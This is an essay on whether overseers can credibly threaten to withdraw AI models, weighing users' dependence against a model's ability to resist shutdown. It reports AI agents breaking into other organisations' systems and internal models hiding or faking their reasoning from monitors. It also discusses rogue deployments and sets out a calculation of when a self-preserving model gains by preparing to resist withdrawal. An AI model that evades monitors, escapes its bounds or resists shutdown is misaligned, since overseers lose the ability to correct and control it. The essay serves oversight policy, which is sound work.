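Estimates of how long the change would take varied widely. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the models themselves was simple. The former Pentagon official pointed to the security approvals and said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, thought certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

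The Pentagon apparently needed seven to eight months to move its work off Anthropic's models. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 11 October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's models, with no effect on operations. The substitutes he named were models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and some with downloadable weights (Stan 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

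The date Claude left Maven is less clear. Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". Sankar's remark shows only that Claude was gone by October. Both men had reasons to make the change sound easy, since Michael had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute and Palantir sells Maven to the Pentagon.

If these accounts are roughly right, Saunders' estimate was too high, at least for most systems. The Pentagon may have hurried its approvals, which it could do because it sets many of its own rules, but a bank or hospital that needs a regulator's consent could not do the same. Some of the most difficult systems may also have received exemptions. Either way, as in Markoff's findings about convicted companies, a sanction that looked ruinous in advance turned out to be bearable.

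Michael claimed that users of Maven preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. A contractor had told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. But this official blamed the Pentagon's own platform, where users couldn't build agents. The comparison therefore doesn't measure what the military lost by giving up Claude, and nobody has published a figure for that loss.

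The Pentagon kept using Claude while it prepared the substitutes, even during a war with Iran. An overseer dealing with a dangerous model would lack that advantage. If the Pentagon had believed that Claude was deceiving intelligence analysts, it could hardly have waited seven months, but shutting Claude down immediately in March would have left its classified networks with no AI model. The case therefore shows that a large institution can stop using a model it relies on if it has time, though an overnight withdrawal would have been much more disruptive.

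So far the removal has held. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted Hegseth's preference for "a clean break" over the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude. A milder sanction can evidently take the overseer more effort than a severe one, even when it would burden users less. A month before the ruling, the court in San Francisco had set aside a separate designation, made under a narrower law. Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that 17 former national security officials asked the full appeals court in October to reconsider.

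Carrying out the threat did not make Anthropic change its terms. The company put its losses from the designation at billions of dollars, yet the two sides were still deadlocked in late October. A credible threat can still fail if the other party cares more about what it would have to give up. The effect on other suppliers is uncertain. Scientific American reports that OpenAI signed a contract for the classified networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion and at first accepted the Pentagon's demand, but after protests it added limits on surveillance much like Anthropic's. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, expected any replacement to have to choose between agreeing to the Pentagon's demands and risking the same designation.

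### OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI had to decide what to do about two of its own models that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) identifies one of the models as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was selling to the public. The other was a more capable model that OpenAI used for research. Of the cases here, this comes closest to the misconduct that the threat of withdrawal is supposed to prevent.

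OpenAI promised a thorough review with outside advisers, overseen by its safety committee and followed by a technical report. Fortune (2026) noted that it gave no date. OODA Loop's *What Happened* reports that OpenAI also delayed a new model, Astra, and argues that the company still had not understood what went wrong. The delay lasted a few months at most, since outside researchers were testing GPT-6 Astra by October. OpenAI does not appear to have withdrawn GPT-5.6 Sol from customers.

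So OpenAI held back a model that no customer yet relied on and kept selling one that customers had begun to use. This is what the argument about embedding predicts, but a developer unconcerned about its customers' dependence might have done the same. The intrusion came from models running inside OpenAI, where they had more freedom than a customer would normally give them. OpenAI could reduce the risk of another by isolating its internal systems better. Withdrawing the public version would have made sense only if customers' copies were likely to do something similar. OpenAI has not explained how it weighed the two options, so its decision is weak evidence about whether customers' dependence made the difference.

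### GPT-4o, removed three times

OpenAI has removed GPT-4o, or a version of it, three times, which allows a comparison between withdrawals of nearly the same model. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, praise bad ideas, and encourage people's anger and doubts. The update had looked good in OpenAI's tests before the release, and users in a trial had liked it, although some of the company's expert testers felt that something was off. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

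This withdrawal affected only one version, and the older version that replaced it was the best possible substitute. It was three days out of date, customers already knew how it behaved, and they didn't have to do anything to switch. Because the flaw was also public and embarrassing, almost any overseer would have acted.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day. It did so because it expected people to prefer GPT-5, which did better on most tests, not to punish GPT-4o or repair a fault. Many people did not prefer the new model. Some had arranged their work around how GPT-4o behaved, and others described losing a friend. Altman promised within about a day to bring it back for paying subscribers, and by the following week they could choose it again. He also promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

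OpenAI could easily reverse the withdrawal because it still had the model and only had to keep running it. Only a small minority of users complained, but many of them were paying customers and they felt strongly. A government that had ordered the removal for safety reasons might have resisted the complaints for longer. Still, OpenAI reversed its decision within days even though the substitute was free and mostly better, so a model's measured ability is a poor guide to how much users will mind its withdrawal.

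In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, but with hundreds of millions of users, that meant hundreds of thousands of people. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not give in. By then it faced several lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged delusions or suicide, which gave it a further reason to retire the model.

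OpenAI failed to remove GPT-4o after it had been available for 15 months and succeeded after 21, so the time a model has been in use does not explain the difference. By the second attempt, fewer people still used it. OpenAI had made newer models the default, adjusted their tone after complaints that GPT-5 was cold, and waited until most users had switched. A developer can therefore deliberately reduce how embedded a model is. But this took six months, during which anyone GPT-4o was harming could keep using it.

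### Tay, Galactica and Grok

Microsoft's withdrawal of Tay in 2016 and Meta's withdrawal of Galactica in 2022 were much simpler. Neither company had a substitute ready or needed one, because people had been experimenting with these models and had not handed any work over to them.

In a more recent case, Elon Musk's company xAI restricted its chatbot Grok instead of withdrawing it. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on the social network X. xAI deleted posts, temporarily stopped Grok from replying there in text, and removed the instructions it blamed for the behaviour. It launched the next version, Grok 4, the day after the worst posts.

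Around the start of 2026, users had Grok produce sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, of children. X first limited Grok's image feature on its network to paying subscribers. When critics objected that it was now selling the abuse, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok altogether in January, but both let it return within about three weeks, after promises of better safeguards.

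Grok's users would have lost little during the blocks, since other chatbots could answer the same questions. The two governments still ended the blocks early, as the American government did with Fable 5. Ending them early shows weakness only if the safeguards fail. In that case, the company has learned that a promise is enough to get its product back, much as companies with deferred prosecution agreements did.

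### Comparing the cases

The table sets out the completed withdrawals by how long people had had to build around the model.

| What the overseer removed | Time in use | What replaced it | Time to remove it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (2016) | Less than a day | Nothing | Immediate | Held |
| Galactica (2022) | Three days | Nothing | Immediate | Held |
| Flattering GPT-4o update (2025) | Three days | Previous version | A day or two | Held |
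| Fable 5 (2026) | Three days | Opus 4.8 | Hours | Lifted after 18 days, with conditions |
| Claude on classified networks (2026) | More than a year | Several rival models | Seven to eight months | Held so far |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT (August 2025) | 15 months | GPT-5 | Immediate | Reversed within days |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT (2026) | 21 months | Newer GPT-5 models | Two weeks' notice | Held |

These cases give some support to the premise that a model becomes harder to withdraw as people come to rely on it. Models only a few days old were gone within hours or days. Removing the one that an institution had built into its work took more than six months, with extended deadlines, exemptions and reluctant staff. The only withdrawal that a developer reversed because users protested was of a model that many of them had become attached to.

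Other cases fit the premise less well. The Pentagon went ahead with removing Claude although it knew how much it depended on the model, and GPT-4o was eventually withdrawn too. Fable 5 came back although hardly anyone had built anything around it, because Anthropic had changed its safeguards and accepted the government's terms. A reversal is therefore not a reliable sign that withdrawal was too costly. A long removal doesn't show that the cost was high either. The Pentagon took seven or eight months partly because Claude posed no danger to it and it could take its time.

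A more basic reason these cases cannot settle the question is that nearly every model in the table that people depended on had a good substitute, or acquired one before it was withdrawn. The bank's cost of withdrawal was V(1 − f)T + M. When f, the share of the work that others can take over at once, is close to 1, the work's monthly value V hardly affects the result. Suppose other models can take over 95% of the work immediately. If a company then gives its model ten times as much work, and V rises from $3 million to $30 million a month, the monthly loss during a withdrawal rises from $0.15 million to $1.5 million. If others can take over only a third, the same growth raises the loss from $2 million to $20 million. We would need evidence from withdrawals in which f was low to learn how steeply the cost rises.

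Overseers avoid the most expensive withdrawals, so the withdrawals that happen are a misleading sample. Suppose that withdrawing ten flawed models would cost $1 billion, $2 billion and so on up to $10 billion, and that each withdrawal would bring a benefit of $4 billion. An overseer that withdraws a model unless the cost exceeds the benefit will withdraw the four cheapest, at an average cost of $2.5 billion. The average for all ten is $5.5 billion. Anyone who studied only those four would conclude that withdrawal is usually affordable, which is true only of the withdrawals that happen. The decisions to keep the other six would leave little public trace. Some would look like OpenAI's decision to keep selling GPT-5.6 Sol, which might have been a concession to customers or a sensible judgement about risk.

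A clear test would need a seriously flawed model doing work that no other model or remaining staff could take over, and an overseer that knew about the flaw and had to decide publicly whether to withdraw the model. The Pentagon's position in February 2026 came close, since it had no other model on its classified networks. But it believed the danger lay in some future operation, so it could give itself six months to find substitutes.

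### Sanctions still pending

The European Union may provide a harder test of the threat to withdraw a model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand that they reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it from the European market. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has not yet ordered a withdrawal.

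Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Some lawyers think the law's exemption for research covers such tests. If so, the Commission would have no power to act on these incidents, even if it wanted to.

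If the Commission does have the power to order a withdrawal, it also has easier options. For a developer with a turnover of €60 billion, the largest fine would be €1.8 billion, and a fine leaves every European customer's service running. The law lets the Commission discuss its concerns with a developer first, and make the developer's promises legally binding in place of further action. Promises brought Fable 5 and Grok back. They may be enough here too, but developers have reason to expect the Commission to prefer them to withdrawal.

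Investigating both companies together makes the threat of withdrawal harder to believe. If the Commission restricted only OpenAI's models, many European customers could move to Anthropic's, and vice versa. If it restricted both at once, each company's customers would lose one of their best substitutes. Acharya and Yorulmazer describe the same kind of protection for banks when several fail together. The Commission could avoid this by restricting the two companies' models one after the other, provided that the first company's models were safe enough to return before the second company's had to be withdrawn.

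The US commerce secretary can still reimpose the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 if Anthropic breaks its commitments. In June, Anthropic's customers could go back to the model they had used the week before. After half a year of building around Fable 5 and its successors, some of them would find going back much harder, and both Anthropic and the government know this.

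## Whether dependence comes before the ability to resist

The argument so far has assumed that the overseer could switch a model off if it wanted to, but that may not stay true. The overseer might become unwilling to withdraw a model after a serious violation because too much depends on the model. The overseer might also become unable to withdraw it because the model could defeat the attempt. Anyone who says that the threat will fail while humans still have full power to carry it out is predicting that the unwillingness will come first.

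If dependence comes first, there will be a period in which the overseer could withdraw the model but won't. At the bank, the model would keep answering customers during this period without having outwitted anyone. A substitute would still solve the problem, but only until the model became able to resist withdrawal.

If a model becomes able to resist withdrawal before people depend on it, the overseer finds out when it tries to withdraw the model and fails. For example, a developer might tell its staff to shut a model down, but copies keep running on machines the developer doesn't control. This could happen even with a model that has no customers, whose withdrawal would cause almost no disruption. Better security might prevent this, but fallbacks would not.

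An overseer can recover more easily from users' dependence on a model than from the model's ability to resist withdrawal. OpenAI restored GPT-4o after users objected to its removal, but later retired it. A developer that has lost control of a model may not get a second chance to withdraw it.

The two dates also affect each other. Let s be the chance that an attempt to withdraw the model succeeds. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one and achieves nothing, the overseer acts only when

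sB ≥ C.

With a benefit B of $4 billion and a cost C of $1 billion, the overseer will try to withdraw the model even if it has only one chance in four of succeeding. If C rises to $3 billion, it needs three chances in four. The overseer would then leave alone a model that could defeat 30% of attempts, even though an attempt would probably succeed. Dependence and a modest ability to resist can therefore protect a model together when neither would be enough alone. But a model that can resist is more dangerous to leave running. If that danger raised B to $12 billion, the overseer would again try with only one chance in four of succeeding.

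### Why dependence might come first

In *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post based on a conversation at the British Foreign Office, Sourbut (2023) lists six properties that make a system hard to switch off. It may become powerful too quickly for anyone to react, or without anyone noticing. It may have no single point of failure. It may be able to defend itself, or to copy itself and spread. The remaining property is dependence, which Sourbut explains with the phrase "too big to fail", adding that people who rely on such a system have a reason to oppose its removal.

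Sourbut expected dependence to cause trouble soonest. Developers competing for market share already want customers to rely on their products, so dependence can grow without any effort by the model. Hiding, self-defence and self-copying mostly benefit the system, and Sourbut thought they would probably come later, with systems capable enough to understand their own situation. Sourbut also predicted that emotional attachment might create as much pressure against switching a system off as economic dependence. The protests over GPT-4o fit that prediction well.

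This reasoning still gives some support to the claim that dependence comes first, but the gap between dependence and the ability to resist may be smaller than it looked in 2023. By July 2026, OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. Defeating a determined shutdown would be much harder, but it is no longer safe to assume the relevant abilities are far off.

Dependence on machines that cannot resist is also much older than language models. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), quoted in *Eliza's world*, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that people can build a computer so deeply into a structure that they cannot remove it "without fatally impairing the whole structure". He called this almost a tautology, but a useful reminder that introducing a computer may be an "irreversible commitment". He thought post-war society could have survived without computers,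 but government and business adopted them so eagerly that they became essential, much as Collingridge's car became hard to change.

Weizenbaum's example is limited because society can depend on a technology without depending on any particular machine. Companies that could not do without computers have since replaced every computer they owned in 1976. Similarly, even if society depends on AI, a threat to withdraw one deceptive model can stay credible as long as society does not depend heavily on that model.

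In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe how dependence on AI could reinforce itself. Companies that hand decisions to AI move faster than those that don't, so their competitors have to follow. Once AI systems set the pace, people need more AI to keep up. The systems begin with emails and end up running departments and supply chains that no human could manage. Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to take the work back. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result "irreversible entanglement" and compare it with a power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense damage. They expect armed forces to become dependent too, because a military without AI would lose to one that had it.

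The comparison with a power grid has the same problem as Weizenbaum's example of computers. A country that could never shut down its grid can still close a dangerous power station if the other stations have spare capacity. The Pentagon likewise removed Claude without giving up AI. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore make a good case that overseers will lose the option of giving up AI altogether, but a weaker one that they will be unable to do without a particular model, unless other models share its flaw or nobody else has the capacity to serve its users.

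In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humans could lose control without any AI resisting. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does the work, that need weakens. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true in some countries that depend on oil. Each company or government that replaces people with AI may be acting sensibly, since those that refuse will fall behind.

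The scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe goes further than the argument about credible threats, because the overseer's own interests change. The bank's managers would still like to be rid of a deceptive model but find withdrawal too expensive. A government that depends on taxes from a model's developer counts the lost revenue in C, and if it no longer needs its citizens' support, it may count less of their suffering in H. Both changes bring forward the date when it stops being willing to act. If that unwillingness never ends, people lose control even if the off switch works.

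The scenario is still some way off. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, according to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite, so the economy still needs a great many people. They also say little about how quickly the change would happen compared with improvements in a model's ability to resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress does continue, models will presumably become better at resisting as well as more useful. A gradual loss of human influence could then become abrupt before it was complete.

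### Why the ability to resist might come first

Customers can build their work around a model only after they get access to it. Its developer's own staff can use it months earlier, and may give it more freedom. A model could therefore become able to resist shutdown before the public depends on it.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees at both companies no longer believed their unreleased models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that these models were far more powerful than the public ones, and that recent advances had made them difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous and some may be trying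 to influence the debate they describe, but there are many of them, and unreleased models did take part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

Outsiders can't easily check such reports. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that developers may run internal systems with fewer safeguards than public ones, though it admits this is speculative because outsiders know so little. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that public scrutiny pushes companies to fix visible problems in released models, and that internal use removes this pressure. It also finds that the law often exempts research without clearly separating it from deployment, so a developer could run its whole business on a model that regulators never examine.

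The best evidence on whether AI models can already resist withdrawal comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR asked whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

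So in March 2026 these companies could still switch their models off if they tried hard enough. But the companies could quietly leave the exercise any time before approving what would be published, and could redact what they had shared, so METR might have missed something unfavourable. METR also expected its finding to go out of date quickly, because it thought more robust rogue deployments would become much more plausible within months.

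One reason for confidence in March may already be weaker. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the most advanced models then had to reason in writing to do hard tasks, which gave monitors a good chance of catching a harmful plan. A METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. By November, Mills' sources were saying that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it, which would make monitors much less likely to catch a harmful plan.

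Abilities may also improve too quickly for anyone to measure them in time. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person, designing the next generation of models without human help. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. Nobody has reported full automation of this kind. But in November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had, by mid-July, crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

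A sudden improvement matters more when the previous model is already embedded. Suppose the bank replaces its model with a new version from the same developer, which takes over the old version's access to accounts, tools and role. If the old version could not have resisted shutdown and the new one can, the second date falls on the day of the upgrade. Dependence would still have come first, but it might have given the bank only a few months to prepare.

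For models that customers already use, dependence probably comes before the ability to resist. Every overseer that tried to remove one of the models in the previous section eventually switched it off, though some first gave in to users or waited months, and no model resisted. The order is much less certain for developers' strongest internal models. METR's March finding is the main reason to think that humans could still overcome a model's resistance, but the companies have since surpassed the models it covers.

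### What a developer would do about its own dangerous model

It is less clear that the ability to resist comes before dependence if the developer counts as a user. Kokotajlo (2026), who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, told senators in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that AI already writes almost all the code at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Kokotajlo expects people at these companies to become something like a board of directors, relying on AI-generated explanations to understand what the company is doing. If so, a developer could become reluctant to withdraw a model before any customer has used it.

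A developer that stopped using its model would lose research time. Suppose the model triples the speed of the developer's research and has put it six months ahead of a rival with a similar model. If the developer finds that its model is dangerous and stops using it for the nine months needed to repair it, it makes only three months' worth of progress while the rival makes nine. Even if no customer loses any service, the developer loses its whole lead.

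Developers also have financial reasons not to withdraw a model. *Just switch it off*, a personal essay, notes that turning off a model in a secure test environment affects few people, while withdrawing one from the market means lost profit, bad publicity and a smaller market share. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Investors will expect a return on that spending, and a developer that pauses may lose customers to cheaper models with downloadable weights.

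National rivalry could also make a government reluctant to withdraw a model. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials who fear falling behind might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control. An official who withdraws a model only when that risk exceeds 10% is treating losing control as ten times as bad as falling behind. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept a chance of three in a million that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Anyone who applied his limit to AI would be treating losing control as more than 300,000 times as bad as falling behind.

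Developers sometimes hold models back. The models that Mills describes are unreleased partly because the companies have struggled to make them safe enough. Anthropic told her that it might slow down or hold back even when that costs it money, and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. After the July intrusion, OpenAI delayed a new model but kept selling an existing one, which suggests that developers find it easier to postpone a release than to withdraw a model already released.

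A developer that finds its model dangerous may therefore keep it for internal use. This protects the public from some misuse and lets the developer keep doing research faster. But inside the company, the model can do the most to shape its successors, and outsiders can see the least. Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### How tolerance affects resistance

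An overseer that tolerates a flawed model gives it time and access. If the bank keeps its deceptive model for another year, it will probably also give the model new tasks and permissions. A reader who commented on Sourbut's post imagined people coming to depend on many limited AI systems until switching them off is unthinkable, even at a 1% risk of extinction. In this scenario, a much more capable AI then emerges from one of these systems and inherits everything they were connected to. Dependence could therefore bring the second date closer.

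But dependence could also remove a model's reason to resist. As Sourbut notes, a system will often do better at a continuing task if it prevents its operator from shutting it down. A model that expects nobody to try to shut it down has less to gain from preventing shutdown, and less reason to hide what it is doing. Tolerance makes resistance easier but also less worthwhile.

A small calculation shows when the second effect works. Suppose a model's only goal is to keep running, and it estimates the chance of an attempt to withdraw it at q. It could defeat half of such attempts by preparing to resist, but the overseer would have a 10% chance of discovering the preparations and would then certainly withdraw it. The model's chance of surviving is 1 − q if it does nothing and 0.9(1 − q/2) if it prepares, so preparing is better only if q is above about 18%. Preparing raises its chance of survival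 from 40% to 63% when q is 60%, but lowers it from 90% to 85.5% when q is 10%.

This holds only if the overseer is strict about resistance even though it is lenient about other faults. If the bank depended on the model so much that it would tolerate the preparations too, discovery would do the model little harm. Suppose the bank would undo any preparations it discovered but would still be only 10% likely to withdraw the model. Preparing would then raise the model's chance of survival from 90% to 94.5%, so it would again have a reason to resist. Moderate dependence might therefore make a calculating model less inclined to resist, but this effect disappears once the bank is so dependent that it would no longer punish an attempt.

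A model that expects not to be withdrawn can also still have reasons to hide. If its goal is to keep refunds low, it would still have reason to avoid retraining. It might also expect the bank to find a substitute eventually, and prepare for that while nobody was likely to act against it.

The first effect is probably stronger for now because it doesn't require the model to have long-term aims. People give useful models more access regardless of the models' aims. The second effect requires a model that plans around its own withdrawal. METR found that agents often deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish hard tasks, but outside artificial scenarios it knew of none that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power. An overseer that tolerates misbehaviour today is therefore giving models more access but is unlikely to make them less inclined to resist.

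## Ways to keep the threat of withdrawal believable

An overseer withdraws a flawed model only if the benefit B is at least as great as the cost C. Some proposals lower C in advance, and others replace withdrawal with a sanction that has a lower cost. Others give the decision to someone less tempted to back down, or limit a provider's growing importance before anyone has to decide. Companies, banks and governments have already tried measures similar to most of these.

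### Fallbacks that work when the bank needs them

In the earlier example, a fallback cost the bank $1.5 million a year and cut the cost of withdrawal from $10 million to $0.5 million, assuming the fallback worked. If the bank has never tested it and it has only a 60% chance of working, withdrawal costs $4.3 million on average. Keeping the deceptive model costs $3 million, so the bank keeps it. If regular tests raise the chance to 95%, the average cost of withdrawal falls to about $1 million and the bank withdraws the model. The break-even point is about 74%. Below that, the bank pays for the fallback but would still keep the model, so its threat to withdraw isn't believable.

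Fallbacks that depend on people can decay quickly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes randomised trials in which people solved problems with an AI assistant until researchers took it away without warning. They then solved 57% of fraction problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. Part of the gap may come from surprise, but an emergency withdrawal would surprise people too.

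The bank could keep its staff in practice by sending them a tenth of all conversations every day. This costs more than letting the model answer, but the bank also learns whether its staff can still do the work. Netflix has long done something similar, running a program that switches off its servers at random during working hours so that engineers find out which services fail when a server goes down. This is easier for Netflix because one server can replace another exactly.

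Chin and colleagues recommend giving an AI system more responsibility in small, reversible steps, and moving it back a step when it does worse than whatever it replaced. They use Klarna as a warning. After its AI assistant took over most customer conversations, service got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the company started hiring people again. But Klarna also succeeded in partly withdrawing the assistant. It could find new staff because many people can do customer service, which would not be true of radiology.

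Portability means being able to move work to another model without starting again. The most useful step for the bank is to keep its own test questions, with the answers it wants, so that it can check a new model in days. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act forbids cloud providers to charge customers for leaving, which makes a related kind of switching cheaper but doesn't help a bank whose prompts work with only one model.

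Using several suppliers is a popular remedy. Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) reports that a paper from techUK, a trade association, recommends more choice of suppliers and more flexible purchasing. But the suppliers' models could share a flaw, and the remaining suppliers might lack the capacity to replace a withdrawn model. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88% of the market for business access to language models in late 2025. If the three were equally large and a regulator withdrew one company's models, the other two would each have to take on 50% more work.

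The bank's supplier should know about whichever fallback the bank chooses. A bank that prepares secretly can manage without the model, but its preparations don't deter the supplier. Showing the supplier the results of a successful rehearsal takes almost no effort.

### What financial regulators already require

A bank may decide not to pay for a fallback if it expects other banks to go without one, because the regulator will then hesitate to order a withdrawal. A rule that applies to every bank solves this problem. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has imposed such a rule since January 2025. It requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and to consider whether they depend too much on one of them. For services that support important functions, a firm needs a sufficiently tested, written exit plan and a contract that obliges the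 supplier to keep providing the service during the transition.

DORA also gives European regulators direct oversight of suppliers that they designate as critical. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the regulators started from the financial firms' own registers. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) reports that the first list named 19 companies, including cloud providers, data centres, networks and suppliers of financial technology. According to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, about 30 supervisors carry out the oversight, which includes yearly risk analyses and on-site inspections. If a critical supplier leaves a serious risk unaddressed, national authorities can, as a last resort, make financial firms suspend its service or end their contracts. The credibility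 of this power to order withdrawal depends on whether the firms' exit plans work.

Britain has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties, suppliers whose failure could harm many financial firms at once. In July 2026 the Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, according to the UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. It designated five more companies in November, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. Designated companies must test how they would cope with disruption, report incidents and assess themselves, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. Financial firms remain responsible for the risks from their own suppliers. Separate British rules require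 banks to plan for leaving an important supplier in a crisis.

At the start of December 2026, neither list included a company whose main business is developing AI models. Google and Microsoft develop models, but regulators listed them as cloud providers. In January, a committee of MPs had urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year (Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). On 2 December, European officials meeting in Paris suggested that DORA's direct oversight would probably extend to specialist AI developers (Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026)).

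Banks that buy access to a model probably already have to plan for losing it. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* notes that DORA counts any outside company that supplies software or data analysis as a technology supplier. The duty to plan covers a good deal of important work. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, takes the 53% figure from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority.

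Both regimes exist mainly to keep services running, so a model that deceives customers without ever going offline could satisfy most of their requirements. Preparing for an outage is much the same as preparing for a withdrawal, so the rules lower C, but they do little to establish when a regulator should order a withdrawal.

Firms also write their exit plans separately. If 50 banks use the same model and 40 of their plans name the same replacement, each plan may pass its own test, but most would fail if the banks all had to switch at once. Supervisors already collect the registers, so they could check for this overlap and ask the replacement's supplier how many of the 40 banks it could serve in the same week.

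Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report that European regulators could have limited control over the foreign cloud providers, even though the list includes some of the providers' EU subsidiaries. The same would be true of most leading AI developers, which are American.

### Smaller sanctions that an overseer would impose

An overseer loses little by imposing a sanction that hurts the developer without interrupting anyone's work. In an earlier example, once withdrawal cost society $4.5 billion, the threat of it could deter only violations that gained the developer $5 million or less, so a developer that would save $10 million by skipping the tests skipped them. Suppose the overseer instead threatens a $30 million penalty, and the developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the overseer will follow through. If the overseer still detects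 half of all violations, the expected loss from skipping the tests is 0.5 × 0.9 × $30 million, or $13.5 million. That is more than the $10 million saved, so the developer runs the tests.

A ban on new customers may be a better penalty of this kind than a fine. In February 2018, after Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred it from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. Existing customers kept their accounts, so the Federal Reserve could keep the limit in place until June 2025. A similar ban on a flawed AI model would cost its developer future sales and stop the model from becoming more embedded while the developer repaired it.

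The evidence that a penalty's certainty can make up for its mildness is mixed. In 2004 a judge in Hawaii began sending people on probation to jail for a few days whenever they broke the rules. Previously, courts had overlooked many violations and then occasionally imposed years in prison. In a randomised trial, people under the new system were less than half as likely to be arrested for a new crime within a year. A larger trial in four other American counties found no clear reduction in arrests. Certainty may work better on companies, which probably weigh consequences more carefully than the people on probation, many of whom were addicted to drugs.

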